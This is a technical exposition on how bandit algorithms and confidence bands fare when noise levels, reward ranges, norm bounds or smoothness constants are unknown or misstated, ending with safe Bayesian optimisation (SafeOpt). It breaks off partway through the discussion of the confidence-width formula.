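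A first reward that low has a probability of about one in 24 million if the true variance is 1, but one in 270 if it is 4. With a variance of 4, this event alone adds about 370 to the expected regret, more than the 276 expected for the whole run when the algorithm is told the correct variance.

A longer run of bad luck can do the same damage. After n plays, the average has to fall below about −σ·√(2·ln T/n). If we ignore the small gap between the options, Gaussian rewards with true variance σ₀² produce such an average with probability of roughly

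exp(−n·(2σ²·ln T/n)/(2σ₀²)) = T^(−σ²/σ₀²).

The number of plays cancels. More plays make the average steadier, but a smaller shortfall is then enough to shut the option out.

Fan and Glynn (2023) prove in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* that this exponent is right for a standard version of the rule. The probability that the worse option gets more than x plays shrinks roughly as x^(−σ²/σ₀²), for x up to nearly T. When the true variance exceeds the assumed one, expected regret therefore grows at least roughly as fast as T^(1 − σ²/σ₀²). The result also holds for Thompson sampling, which picks each option with its probability of being the best given the data. The table leaves out constant factors.

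| True variance ÷ assumed variance | Tail exponent | Growth of expected regret | At T = 1,000,000 | At T = 100,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | log T | 13.8 | 18.4 |
| 2 | −1/2 | T^(1/2) | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 4 | −1/4 | T^(3/4) | 31,600 | 1,000,000 |

An algorithm tuned to the correct variance has no margin for error. Its probability of losing a fixed share of all rounds is already about 1/T, which is as high as logarithmic expected regret allows. Fan and Glynn prove that this holds for every algorithm with the lowest possible expected regret for Gaussian rewards. The mean of the squared regret also grows roughly in proportion to T, so low expected regret gives little protection against a single very bad run.

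If the algorithm instead overrates the worse option, it keeps playing that option, and the falling average corrects the mistake. For the error to last a whole run, the number of lucky rewards would have to be proportional to T, whereas about log T unlucky ones are enough to make the algorithm stop playing the best option.

A user may not notice the problem in testing. Fan and Glynn show that in almost every run, the number of plays of the worse option eventually settles near 2σ²·ln T/Δ², even if the assumed variance σ² is too small. The growth in the average loss comes from rare runs with very large losses. In simulations where the two options had average rewards of 0.1 and 0, the assumed variance was 1, and the true variance was between 1 and 4, the measured tail exponents approached the predicted values.

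### Correlated rewards

Even with the correct variance, the guarantee can fail if successive rewards from an option are not independent. Fan and Glynn consider rewards in which a fraction β of each deviation from the mean carries over to the next reward. An average of many such rewards has (1 + β)/(1 − β) times the variance of an average of independent ones. For β = 0.5 the ratio is 3, so the effect resembles understating the variance by a factor of 3. The tail exponent is then at least −1/3, and expected regret grows roughly as T^(2/3) or faster, where T^(2/3) is 10,000 for a million rounds. Their simulations suggest the bound on the exponent is exact.

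Rewards that are either 0 or 1 leave some margin, because an unlucky reward can't be lower than 0. If the best option succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the runner-up 70 per cent, the exponent is −1.34 for independent rewards. If the best option still succeeds 80 per cent of the time overall, but 82.5 per cent after a success and 70 per cent after a failure, the exponent rises to −1.00 and the margin is gone. If those two rates are 87.5 and 50 per cent, which also give 80 per cent overall, the exponent is −0.58 and expected regret grows as a power of T.

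### Why estimating the noise is not enough

The user could try to estimate the noise level from the rewards. *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (2026) describes two common shortcuts. One uses the observed variance, which generally underestimates the variance proxy because the true variance is only a lower bound on it. The other uses Hoeffding's lemma, which gives a safe value of one quarter of the squared range when the range of the rewards is known, but this can be far too large. For a reward that is 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, the variance is 0.0099, the smallest valid proxy is about 0.107, and the safe value is 0.25.

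*Bandit algorithms* (Ashutosh, Kagrecha and colleagues, 2020) proves that no estimation method can fully solve the problem. An algorithm is *consistent* over a class of reward distributions if its regret grows more slowly than any power of T on every bandit problem in the class. If the class contains all bounded distributions, or all sub-Gaussian ones whatever their variance proxy, a consistent algorithm's regret must grow faster than log T on every bandit problem with a suboptimal option. An algorithm with logarithmic regret for one value of σ is therefore inconsistent over the whole class.

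The proof uses rare large rewards, much as the price of adaptivity result uses rare steep samples. If an option with an average reward of 0.5 gains a one-in-10,000 chance of a 20,000 reward, its average rises to about 2.5, but the first thousand plays will probably look the same as before. A smaller chance of a larger reward makes the change even harder to detect. An algorithm that has to allow for every such change cannot limit its tests of an apparently poor option to a number that grows only logarithmically with the total number of plays.

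Knowing the shape of the distribution can rule out these changes. *Adaptation to the Range in K-Armed Bandits* (Hadiji and Stoltz, 2020) cites earlier work that achieved logarithmic regret for Gaussian rewards with unknown means and variances. A user who is sure that the rewards are Gaussian can therefore get logarithmic regret without knowing the variance. Ordinary reward data rarely justify that confidence, particularly about the far tails.

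### Widening the interval

Ashutosh and colleagues also propose an algorithm, R-UCB, that needs no noise level. Its index is

μ̂ + √(f(t)·ln t / n),

where f is a function that grows without limit but more slowly than any power of t. Eventually f(t) exceeds any fixed multiple of the true σ², and the interval becomes wide enough. From then on, regret is at most about 4·f(t)·ln t/Δ for each suboptimal option, which can be arbitrarily close to logarithmic growth.

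When this guarantee takes effect depends on the unknown noise level σ, because the proof requires f(t) to exceed 8σ². If f(t) = ln t, this takes about 3,000 rounds for σ = 1 but 79 trillion for σ = 2. With f(t) = (ln t)², 286 rounds are enough for σ = 2, but for a gap of 0.1, the regret bound after a million rounds is about 105,000, which is more than the algorithm would lose by always playing the worse option.

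A rough guess of the noise can shorten the wait. Ashutosh and colleagues suggest f(t) = 8σ² plus a slowly growing term, where σ is the guess. In their test, one option had a standard deviation of 10 and the guess was 8, so they set f(t) = 512 + ln t. This produced lower regret than ln t alone. However, the proof requires f(t) to reach 800, which takes about 10¹²⁵ rounds, so the growing term could not have corrected the guess's error in any real run.

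Fan and Glynn's repair multiplies the amount of exploration by a fixed factor 1 + b. For Gaussian rewards the index becomes

μ̂ + σ·√(2·(1 + b)·ln t / n),

so the interval is wider by a factor of √(1 + b). If the assumed variance is correct, the tail exponent improves from −1 to −(1 + b). Regret also stays logarithmic for all sub-Gaussian rewards with a variance proxy of up to (1 + b)·σ².

Guaranteeing the lighter tail multiplies the logarithmic regret by 1 + b. Setting b = 3 covers a fourfold error in the variance and raises the regret in the earlier example from 276 to about 1,105. Without this adjustment, an understated variance would make regret grow at the rate T^(3/4). Fan and Glynn prove that the same factor applies to any algorithm that guarantees the lighter tail across the whole class.

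The same widening protects against some correlation between rewards. This has been proved for rewards that take finitely many values and follow a Markov chain, in which the next reward depends only on the current one, as long as the correlation is not too strong for the chosen b. No such proof covers the continuous rewards with carry-over β, although simulations with a suitable b produced the intended tails.

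For Gaussian rewards, choosing b amounts to entering a larger variance, so the user still has to supply a number they are confident in. The repair gives that number a clear meaning and reduces performance only modestly, so it is more practical than R-UCB when someone can name a generous upper limit on the noise. Users who can't name one can use R-UCB, but they don't know when its guarantee begins.

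### An unknown range of rewards

Many bandit algorithms assume that rewards lie between two known numbers, m and M. Simple UCB rules that use this range have logarithmic regret on each fixed problem, and they also keep regret over T rounds below order (M − m)·√(T·ln T) on all problems at once. The logarithmic bound describes the long run, and its constant can be huge when two options are nearly equal, but the square-root bound covers those cases too.

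Hadiji and Stoltz prove that an algorithm that doesn't know the range [m, M] of the rewards must trade off its worst-case regret against its regret on each fixed problem. If it keeps regret below (M − m)·Φ(T) for every range and every problem, its regret on each fixed problem must grow at least as fast as T/Φ(T). When Φ(T) is of order √T, that regret is also at least of order √T.

The argument compares two problems with different reward ranges. In the first, an option is worse than the best by Δ. In the second, that option pays about 2Δ/ε above its usual average with a small probability ε, which raises its average by about 2Δ and makes it the best option. The range grows to about 2Δ/ε, so the guarantee allows a regret of 2Δ·Φ(T)/ε. With ε = 8·Φ(T)/T, that is a quarter of ΔT, which is less than the regret from neglecting the changed option. But the data look the same in both problems until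 a large reward appears, so the algorithm must play the option often enough to have a fair chance of seeing one, even in the first problem, where none exists.

With Φ(T) = √T, ε is 0.008 for a million rounds, and the proof's long-run formula requires about 62 plays of each worse option. For 100 million rounds, it requires 625. With a known range, the same increase in rounds would raise the number of plays by only a third.

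This trade-off also applies to R-UCB, which works without a known range. Since its regret on fixed problems is nearly logarithmic, any guarantee over all problems must be nearly proportional to T, which makes it close to worthless.

Hadiji and Stoltz's algorithm, AHB, lets the user choose a point on the trade-off by setting α. It gives more weight to options with higher estimated rewards, adjusts those weights to the scale of the data, and plays a random option with a probability that shrinks as t^(−α). Over T rounds it makes about T^(1−α) random plays, which set the regret on a fixed problem, while the bound over all problems grows as T^α. For α = 3/4 and a million rounds, the two rates are about 32 and 32,000, ignoring constants.

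This difficulty arises only when M, the upper end of the range, is unknown. If the user knows M, both of the usual rates are possible again up to constants, at least with separate algorithms, even if m is unknown. This covers learners that minimise non-negative losses, since a loss of zero is the highest possible reward. Knowing only m does not help, because a rare, very large reward is still possible.

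Hadiji and Stoltz show experimentally that UCB can fail when the assumed reward scale is too large or too small. They ran it for 100,000 rounds on ten options, one with an average reward of about 0.6 and the others with about 0.5, at several reward scales. When the assumed scale was ten times too large, the algorithm effectively played at random, because the term UCB adds to each option's average is still 0.58 after 10,000 plays of each option, far more than the gap of 0.1. When the assumed scale was 100 times too small, regret grew linearly.

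Giving UCB a scale ten times too small led to linear regret when the rewards were noisy, but improved the results when their standard deviation was about 0.1. In the second case, the understated scale of 0.12 happened to match the noise, while the true range of 1.2 made UCB far too cautious. AHB had lower regret than correctly scaled UCB in every test over this horizon, despite its worse theoretical rate.

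### Linear bandits without a norm bound

In linear bandits, the user must supply a noise level R and a bound S on the norm of the hidden vector. *Gray-Box Optimization using Optimism in the Face of Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the leading analysis of the optimistic approach still requires such a bound. S limits what the algorithm has to consider possible in directions it has not tried. Gales and colleagues tested a version of OFUL with no such limit. They gave it one option worth 1 and another worth almost nothing, whose vector grew by half each round. Uncertainty about the growing option never fell far enough for the algorithm to stop playing it, so regret grew almost linearly. Ordinary OFUL with a correct S did well.

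OFUL can sometimes recover from an S that is too small. In the failure described at the start, the better option's vector stopped growing at length 0.05, which was too short for OFUL to switch to it. When Gales and colleagues let the vector grow to length 1, OFUL eventually switched. By the formula for the ellipsoid, at 99 per cent confidence and ignoring noise, the switch comes in round 55, nine rounds late, with about 85 in lost reward. Recovery therefore depends on which options the environment offers later, which the user does not control.

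NAOFUL shrinks the stabilising weight λ instead of taking S as an input. Its regret can be as high as twice the norm in each round before its ellipsoid becomes valid. Shrinking λ faster shortens this phase but can increase the main part of the regret bound. The table assumes a norm of 100 and omits logarithms from the last column.

| λ shrinks in proportion to | Ellipsoid valid from round | Growth of the main term |
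|---|---|---|
| 1/(ln(1 + t))² | about 10⁴³ | √T |
| 1/t | 10,000 | √T |
| 1/t² | 100 | √T, with a larger constant |
| exp(−√t) | 85 | T^(3/4) |

When nothing is known about the norm, Gales and colleagues recommend shrinking λ as a power of t. The main term of the regret then has the same order as OFUL's, and not knowing S adds an amount that does not grow with T. If λ shrinks as 1/t², this amount is at most about 20,000 when the norm is 100.

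If the set of options is fixed and known in advance, an algorithm without S can match the regret of one given S, up to constant and logarithmic factors. A second algorithm, OLSOFUL, starts with a warm-up of order d·log d rounds, where d is the dimension. It first plays at most 2d options that point in well-spread directions, then repeatedly plays the most uncertain option until no option's uncertainty exceeds a set level. The warm-up data replace λ, so the algorithm no longer needs S. The warm-up adds regret proportional to the norm, but some regret of this kind is unavoidable, because even an algorithm given S may have to try about d options before it finds the good one.

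Both methods still need the noise level R. Gales and colleagues also expect difficulties with kernels, where the RKHS norm replaces the hidden vector's norm, because shrinking λ increases the effective number of dimensions.

### Tightening a bound with data

*Empirical Bound Information-Directed Sampling for Norm-Agnostic Bandits* presents EBIDS, an algorithm that starts with a deliberately large bound B on the true vector's norm, entered by the user, and lowers it as data arrive. With high probability, the true vector lies in the confidence ellipsoid, so its norm is at most the norm of the estimate plus the ellipsoid's longest half-axis. EBIDS uses this sum instead of B whenever the sum is smaller.

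Suppose B is 100, the estimate has length 6, and the longest half-axis is (4 + B)/5. The 4 comes from the noise, and the 5 reflects the data in the least explored direction. The new bound is 6 + 104/5 = 26.8. Replacing B with 26.8 shortens the half-axis to about 6.2 and gives a bound of about 12.2.

The algorithm deliberately collects the necessary data by picking the option with the lowest ratio of squared estimated regret to expected information. During an initial phase, the expected information covers both the best option and the least explored direction. If this phase is long enough and puts enough weight on that direction, the norm bound comes within any chosen factor of the true norm. The regret bound for later rounds then no longer depends on B, but the regret bound for the initial phase still grows roughly in proportion to B when B is large.

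The paper's experiment used ten options, 500 rounds and a true norm of 5.77. Two existing algorithms had linear regret with B = 1. With B = 100 their regret grew more slowly than T, but early exploration added a lot of regret. EBIDS also started from B = 100 and had lower regret than both of them and than NAOFUL and OLSOFUL.

But EBIDS can only lower B, its bound on the norm. If B starts below the true norm, the ellipsoid may not contain the true vector, and the algorithm cannot correct B. In Zhao and colleagues' terms, EBIDS is only partially parameter-free. It must also be given the noise level of every option.

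*Minimum Empirical Divergence for Sub-Gaussian Linear Bandits* (Balagopalan and Jun, 2024) analyses what happens when the noise level is set too low. The algorithm, LinMED, takes guesses for both the noise level and the norm, and either guess may be too high or too low. It chooses options at random, giving less weight to those that look worse relative to the remaining uncertainty. An understated noise level makes these weights too small but never zero. Balagopalan and Jun prove that regret still grows more slowly than T, with an extra factor that increases the more the noise level is understated. They also present a version that eliminates options that look clearly inferior, which is easier to analyse, but its guarantee does not cover an understated noise level.

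## Why data cannot certify how smooth a function is

A user who cannot vouch for an initial bound like the one EBIDS needs cannot solve the problem by estimating a Lipschitz constant from data alone. A small example shows why.

Suppose an engineer measures a function without error at 11 evenly spaced settings from 0 to 1, and every value lies on a straight line of slope 1. The Lipschitz constant L is then at least 1. If the function also has a triangular spike of height 0.5 and total width 0.02, centred at 0.55, the spike fits between the measurements at 0.5 and 0.6. All 11 values stay the same, but L is 51. A spike of the same height but half the width would make L 101, and narrower spikes would raise it without limit. Adding measurements rules out only spikes too wide to fit between them. A thousand randomly placed measurements have a 37 per cent chance of all missing a spike of width 0.001,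 and a 99 per cent chance of all missing one of width 0.00001.

Measurements therefore give only a lower bound on L, but a safety claim needs an upper bound. If the function measures zero at all 11 settings, it can rise to at most 0.05·L between them, which is 0.05 if L is 1 and 2.5 if L is 50. Estimates of an RKHS norm have the same weakness. However, anyone who knows a neural network's weights can use them to compute an upper bound on L.

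### An estimate can adapt, but a confidence band cannot

Real measurements are noisy, and the Lipschitz constant is only one way to describe smoothness. Statisticians use classes with an exponent s and a constant B. For s up to 1, a function belongs to the class if |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ B·|x − y|^s for all x and y, so with s = 1 the constant B is a Lipschitz bound. Smaller exponents allow rougher functions, and exponents above 1 put similar limits on derivatives. With n noisy observations, the smallest achievable worst-case error over the whole interval is of order

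(log n / n)^(s/(2s+1)).

For a million observations, and ignoring constants, this is 0.061 for s = 1/2, 0.024 for s = 1 and 0.011 for s = 2.

Some estimators reach all of these rates without being given s or B. Bull (2011), in *Honest adaptive confidence bands and self-similar functions*, uses one that splits the data into coarse and fine detail and keeps every scale up to the finest one at which some detail stands out clearly from the noise. The estimator leaves out any bump hidden by the noise, but such a bump adds no more error, up to constants, than is unavoidable for functions that rough, so leaving it out does little harm to the guarantee. The error is small for smooth functions and larger for rough ones, but the user does not know which kind produced the data.

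A *confidence band* gives an interval at every x, and the whole function should lie inside the band with probability at least 1 − α. The band is *honest* over a class of functions if this holds for every function in the class once the sample reaches a size that does not depend on the function. Low (1997), in *On Nonparametric Confidence Intervals*, proved that an honest interval cannot adapt to the function's smoothness, even at a single point. If the user allows for functions with only k derivatives, the expected length of an honest interval from n observations is at least of order n^(−k/(2k+1)), even when the true function has infinitely many derivatives. For k = 1 and a million observations, this rate is 0.01, while a user who could assume a very smooth function would get close to 0.001.

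Safety claims depend on this difference. Suppose that, after a million observations, a machine setting's estimated performance is 0.05 above the safety limit. By the rates above, if s = 1, the error is about 0.024 and the setting is safe. If s = 1/2, the error may be 0.061 and the setting may be unsafe. The estimate is the same in both cases, so the user needs a valid band to know whether to proceed. As Genovese and Wasserman put it in 2008, we can know that we are close to the true function without being able to demonstrate it.

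### A bump too small to find

The proof compares functions that are hard to tell apart. Suppose f₀ is smooth, f₁ is the same function with a small bump at x, and the probability of any event differs by at most 10 percentage points between the two. An honest 95 per cent interval contains f₁(x) at least 95 per cent of the time when f₁ is true, and so at least 85 per cent of the time when f₀ is true. When f₀ is true, the interval also contains f₀(x) at least 95 per cent of the time. It therefore contains both values at least 80 per cent of the time, so its expected length is at least 0.8 times the height of the bump. Low also uses the functions between f₀ and f₁, which raises 0.8 to 0.9.

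For a confidence band, the bump is harder to find because it may be anywhere. *On Adaptive Inference and Confidence Bands* (Hoffmann and Nickl, 2011) tests a flat density against many alternatives with one bump each. With a million observations between 0 and 1, and the interval divided into 1,000 cells, a flat density puts about 500 observations in each half of every cell. Each alternative raises the density by 6.3 per cent in the left half of one cell and lowers it by 6.3 per cent in the right half, so the expected counts there become 532 and 468. Rounding off the bump's corners would barely change these numbers.

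The difference of about 63 is twice its standard deviation, which would be fair evidence if we knew which cell to check. But when the density is flat, about 23 of the 1,000 cells show a difference that large by chance. With these numbers, the calculation behind Hoffmann and Nickl's proof implies that any test's probability of a false alarm and its highest probability of missing a bump add up to at least 0.88.

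An honest 95 per cent band cannot reliably be narrow on flat densities, because it would then give an impossibly accurate test for bumps. The test would report a bump whenever one of the 1,000 bumped densities fits inside the band. If there is a bump, the test misses it at most 5 per cent of the time. If the density is flat, a false alarm requires either that the band fails to contain the flat density, which happens at most 5 per cent of the time, or that the band is at least 0.063 wide somewhere. Since the two error rates of any test must add up to at least 0.88, the band must be at least 0.063 wide somewhere in at least 78 per cent of samples from a flat density.

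### Assumptions that exclude the spike

Sometimes a user knows the shape of the function. Low points out that adaptive intervals exist for functions that are monotone and at most Lipschitz smooth. A spike rises and then falls, so a function that only rises cannot contain one. Without noise, its value between two measurements must lie between the measured values. An engineer may well know that more load always means more wear, so monotonicity is easier to defend than a value for L.

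Hoffmann and Nickl consider a smooth class and a rough class of functions, and exclude the ones that cause the problem, namely every rough function within a distance ρ of some smooth one. To build the band, they compute a preliminary estimate and measure its distance to the nearest smooth function. If the distance is large, they use the width suited to the rough class, and otherwise the narrower width. They prove that an honest adaptive band exists if and only if ρ is at least of the order of the best achievable error for the rough class. In effect, the user assumes that the function is either smooth or detectably rough.

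The excluded zone shrinks as data accumulate, so every fixed rough function eventually leaves it. The band therefore eventually covers any given function, but the sample size at which this starts depends on the function. Statisticians call such a band *dishonest*. R-UCB's guarantee has the same defect because it begins at a time that depends on the unknown noise level. Building the band also requires B, and Hoffmann and Nickl prove that the width of an honest band must grow with a power of B, so a band built without B cannot have the best rate for every B. A user who knows B and the rough exponent can always use the wide band, which is honest without exclusions.

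*Self-similarity*, the condition in Bull's paper, lets a user infer a function's roughness at the fine scales hidden by noise from its roughness at the coarser scales the user can observe. The scales are numbered in levels, each twice as fine as the one before. For every level j above a starting level, Bull requires the function to have substantial detail somewhere between level j and level ρ·j, where ρ is now a whole number. "Substantial" means at least a fraction ε of the most that the function's smoothness class allows. Bull's band is honest for self-similar functions with any B and any exponent up to a chosen maximum, and it shrinks at the best rate for each.

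Bull also shows that the condition can hardly be weakened. If the gaps between levels with substantial detail may grow even slightly faster, no adaptive band exists, not even a dishonest one. A function drawn at random from a natural distribution is self-similar for some ε and ρ with probability 1, but the user has to choose both numbers in advance. That fact is less reassuring for engineered systems, which are not random draws. A machine with one narrow resonance in an otherwise smooth response looks smooth at coarse scales and rough at fine ones, which the condition excludes.

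Bull suggests setting ε and ρ from knowledge of the field, or by convention, as people do with the 95 per cent confidence level. Armstrong (2018), in *Adaptation Bounds for Confidence Bands under Self-Similarity*, proves that the band must be wider by a factor of order ε^(−1/(2s+1)) than if the smoothness were known. For s = 1, this expression is about 2.2 when ε = 0.1 and 10 when ε = 0.001. A user cannot learn ε from the data either, because a band that allows for a small ε has to be wide even when the function is far more self-similar than required.

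Armstrong's bound also shows when self-similarity is worth assuming. Suppose s = 1 and the true B is 1, but the user is sure only that B is at most 100. Band widths grow as the cube root of B, so a band built for B = 100 is 4.6 times too wide. Assuming self-similarity with ε = 0.1 can reduce that factor to about 2.2, ignoring constants. With ε = 0.01 the factor is 4.6 again, so the assumption doesn't help. The user has replaced the unknown constant B with another unknown constant, ε, and a cautious choice of ε can widen the band as much as a cautious choice of B.

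### Measuring the error on average

A narrow spike matters less if the error is a root mean square over all settings instead of a maximum. The triangular spike of height 0.5, narrowed to a width of 0.001, contributes 0.009 to this average. In *Adaptive Confidence Sets in L^2*, Bull and Nickl (2011) show that, with error measured this way, honest confidence sets can adapt to any smoothness between r and 2r, with no functions excluded.

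A user can estimate the average error of an adaptive estimate from data to within order n^(−r/(2r+1/2)), where r is the smallest smoothness exponent allowed. For r = 1 and a million observations, this is 0.004. The best average error is 0.01 for functions with exponent 1 and 0.004 for those with exponent 2, so this precision is enough to certify both. For exponent 4 the best average error is 0.002, which is too small for the user to certify. When the exponents span more than a factor of two, honest adaptation again requires removing functions that look deceptively smooth.

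Up to that limit, users can build Bull and Nickl's set without a bound on the norm of the function. But the sample size at which the coverage gets close to the stated level depends on that norm. The norm is then an unknown constant in the coverage bound, so users still cannot verify the coverage at a given sample size.

*Adaptive Confidence Sets for Binary Regression Without Design Smoothness* (Aronow and Lopatto, 2026) extends the factor-of-two result to yes-or-no outcomes. The function f(x) is the probability of success for a case with features x, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. The cases come from an unknown density g. The data only allow us to measure an estimate's error multiplied by g, because rare kinds of cases contribute fewer observations. Mukherjee and Sen had earlier corrected for this by estimating g, which required g to be more than twice as smooth as the smoothest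 f considered.

Aronow and Lopatto do not estimate the density g. They assume only that it lies between two known positive constants, c and C. Multiplying by g therefore cannot make the part of the error at observable scales vanish, so a bound on the weighted error also bounds the unweighted error. The assumed smoothness of f provides an allowance for finer detail. g can be arbitrarily rough without slowing the rate, but the method treats c, C, the range of exponents and a bound on the norm of f as known. The lower limit c is essential because no data would come from a region where g was zero.

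Cai, Low and Ma (2012), in *Adaptive Confidence Bands for Nonparametric Regression Functions*, relax the requirement in another way. Their bands adapt to smoothness, but the function may fall outside them at a small set of points. Both approaches suit a user who cares about average accuracy, such as a forecaster with many cases, but are a poor fit for a rule that no trial may be dangerous. A root-mean-square error of 0.01 is compatible with an error of 0.5 on one setting in 2,500, and an optimiser may select that setting if its performance is overestimated.

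### When every trial counts

A learner that only wants low regret does not have to certify anything, so it might seem to escape the problem. In the *continuum-armed bandit*, the options are all the numbers between 0 and 1, and option x has an unknown average reward f(x). The standard algorithm divides the interval into K equal pieces and runs an ordinary bandit algorithm on them. If f has Lipschitz constant L, the best piece falls short of the best option by at most about L/K, so over T rounds the regret is of order

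T·L/K + √(KT).

The best K is about L^(2/3)·T^(1/3), which gives regret of order T^(2/3)·L^(1/3).

Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the best choice for L = 1 is 100 pieces, with regret of about 10,000. For L = 1,000, it is 10,000 pieces, with regret of about 100,000. A user who enters L = 1 when the true value is 1,000 gets a regret bound of 10 million, which is worthless because rewards lie between 0 and 1 and regret cannot exceed a million. Entering 1,000 when the true value is 1 gives regret of about 100,000, ten times that of the best choice.

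*Adaptivity to Smoothness in X-armed bandits* (Locatelli and Carpentier, 2018) proves that no algorithm can match the best regret for every smoothness level without further information. *Contextual Bandits with Continuous Actions* (Krishnamurthy, Langford and colleagues, 2019) shows that when the Lipschitz constant L is unknown and at least 1, the best achievable regret over T rounds is of order T^(2/3)·√L, compared with T^(2/3)·L^(1/3) when L is known. For L = 1,000 and a million rounds, these rates give about 316,000 when L is unknown and 100,000 when it is known. At L = 10,000, the bound for unknown L reaches a million and guarantees nothing, while the bound for known L is about 215,000.

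A rough calculation explains the square root. A spike of height Δ has a width of order Δ/L, so it could be in any of about L/Δ places. Detecting it takes about 1/Δ² trials in each place, and each trial adds about Δ to the regret if no spike is there. The whole search therefore adds about L/Δ². For L = 1,000 and Δ = 0.316, this is about 10,000, which is the most regret a learner can incur and still achieve the best rate for L = 1. A learner that achieves this rate may therefore miss a spike of this height and lose about 0.316 in each of a million rounds.

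A learner that doesn't know the smoothness performs worse because the poor choices it makes while searching count against it. If only the quality of the final choice matters, the learner can explore freely and adapt to unknown smoothness, as *Adaptation to Misspecified Kernel Regularity in Kernelised Bandits* (2023) notes. Even then, the error bound contains the unknown smoothness, so the user cannot calculate how good the final choice is.

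### The price of an unknown exponent

Hadiji (2019), in *Polynomial Cost of Adaptation for X-Armed Bandits*, works out what a learner can achieve when it knows neither the constant nor the exponent. The assumption concerns only the neighbourhood of a best option x*, where f(x*) − f(x) is at most L·|x* − x|^α. A larger α means a flatter peak, which is easier to find. If a learner keeps its regret below some level R on functions with flat peaks, its regret on sharper ones must be at least of order

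T·L^(1/(α+1))·R^(−α/(α+1)).

Lower regret on easy problems therefore means higher regret on hard ones. Hadiji shows that the best possible compromises differ in a single parameter, m, between 1/2 and 1. Regret grows as T raised to the larger of m and 1 − m·α/(α+1). The table gives these rates for a million rounds and L = 1, omitting constant and logarithmic factors.

| Exponent α | Known smoothness | Unknown, m = 1/2 | Unknown, m = 2/3 |
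|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 31,600 | 100,000 | 46,400 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 31,600 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 1,400 | 1,900 | 10,000 |

Setting m = 2/3 matches the known-smoothness rate only at α = 1. The user still has to decide which problems matter most, but the guarantee holds for every choice of m. According to Hadiji, earlier algorithms had no guarantee if the user overestimated the smoothness.

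Hadiji's algorithm, MeDZO, reaches every rate in the family. It starts with a very fine division of the interval, then repeatedly doubles the length of the stage and halves the number of pieces. Because a coarser division could lose a narrow peak found earlier, MeDZO adds an option for each earlier stage that replays a random choice from that stage. On average, this option does as well as the earlier stage did. The proven bound contains a factor of 412·(log₂ R)^(3/2), where R is now the target regret that the user enters. This factor is about 13,000 for R = 1,000, so at a million rounds the theorem describes how regret grows but gives no usable limit on it.

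Extra information can restore the best rates. Hadiji reports that one of Locatelli and Carpentier's conditions for this is knowing the highest average reward, which lets a learner tell whether it has found the peak or should keep searching. Gur, Momeni and Wager (2021), in *Smoothness-Adaptive Contextual Bandits*, study a related problem in which a learner chooses between two options after seeing information about each case, such as a viewer's taste in films. They prove the same kind of impossibility, and show that self-similarity allows a learner to match the best rate up to logarithmic factors. Self-similarity does not make the problem easier for a learner that already knows the smoothness, so the gain comes from being able to estimate it.

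Krishnamurthy and colleagues also change the comparator, from the single best option to the best *smoothed* option, which picks at random within a distance h of some point. A spike much narrower than h then has little effect, and regret over T rounds is of order √(T/h) with no assumption about the function. For h = 0.01 and a million rounds, this is 10,000. The user chooses h, so it is known, but the guarantee no longer covers what the learner loses by missing a narrow peak. An algorithm that has to cover every h at once has higher regret, of order (√T)/h, or 100,000 in this example.

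### Estimating L under a further assumption

Bubeck, Stoltz and Yu (2011), in *Lipschitz Bandits without the Lipschitz Constant*, estimate L and reach the same rate as when L is known, T^(2/3)·L^(1/3), assuming that the function's second derivative is at most M in absolute value. Their algorithm first explores uniformly and averages the rewards in each of m equal bins. It estimates L as m times the largest difference between the averages of neighbouring bins, then uses this estimate to choose the number of pieces for the rest of the run.

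Without noise, the estimate never exceeds L, like the slopes between the engineer's 11 measurements, and it falls short of L by at most 7M/m. If M is 10 and 100 bins give an estimate of 5, then L lies between 5 and 5.7. The upper limit depends on the bound on the second derivative, because a function whose slope can change only gradually cannot have a narrow spike.

This does not contradict the lower bound of Krishnamurthy and colleagues. In the example with L = 1,000, the slope of the critical spike must change from 1,000 to −1,000 within about 0.0003, which requires a second derivative of order 3 million. The critical spikes become smaller and sharper as T grows, so any fixed M eventually rules them out. The algorithm can rely on this without being given M, which appears only in the regret bound. But certifying L after a given number of trials requires a value for M, and measurements cannot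 provide one because a hidden spike raises M along with L.

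## Safe exploration with an assumed bound on the unknown function

A regret bound may contain an unknown constant such as M, but a program that must certify each machine setting before trying it needs a number. In safe Bayesian optimisation, the user supplies that number as an assumed bound on the unknown function's RKHS norm.

Many engineers use Bayesian optimisation, the underlying technique. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 papers that applied it to controllers and robots on actual hardware. Researchers have used the safe versions on quadrotors, robot arms and deep brain stimulation, where one bad setting can destroy equipment or hurt a patient.

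### How the safe set grows

Most of these versions descend from SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues published in 2015. The user supplies a safety threshold h, at least one setting known to be safe, a kernel k and a Lipschitz constant L. After t trials with measurements y, Gaussian process regression gives an estimate and an uncertainty for every setting x:

μ_t(x) = k_t(x)ᵀ(K_t + λI)⁻¹y

σ_t²(x) = k(x, x) − k_t(x)ᵀ(K_t + λI)⁻¹k_t(x).

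K_t holds the kernel values between all pairs of tried settings, k_t(x) holds those between x and each tried setting, and λ is the noise variance the user assumes. The second formula uses the tried settings but not the measurements y, so with a fixed kernel a surprising measurement does not increase the uncertainty σ. Any allowance for a rough function has to come from the factor β that multiplies σ.

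SafeOpt draws the band μ_t(x) ± β_t·σ_t(x) and keeps only the part that also lies inside all earlier bands. Write ℓ_t(x) for the lower edge of what remains. A new setting x' joins the safe set if some x already in the set satisfies

ℓ_t(x) − L·d(x, x') ≥ h.

If the lower edge of the band at x, ℓ_t(x), is 0.8 above the threshold and L is 10, every setting within a distance of 0.08 of x joins the safe set. This step is sound as long as the band contains f, because f(x) is then at least ℓ_t(x) and f can fall by at most L·d(x, x') between x and x'.

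SafeOpt chooses its next trial from two groups of settings in the safe set. Possible maximisers are settings whose upper edge is at least as high as the highest lower edge in the set, so they may still be the best. Possible expanders are settings where a result as high as the upper edge would add at least one new setting to the safe set. SafeOpt tries the setting with the widest band across both groups, then updates the model.

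### The three constants in β

The whole argument rests on the band containing f at every setting and in every round, with probability at least 1 − δ. For λ of at most 1, Fiedler and colleagues use

β_t = B + (R/√λ)·√(ln det(I + K_t/λ) + 2·ln(1/δ)),

where B is the user's bound on the norm and R is the noise parameter. This is the kernel counterpart of the ellipsoid radius in OFUL, with B in the place of S.

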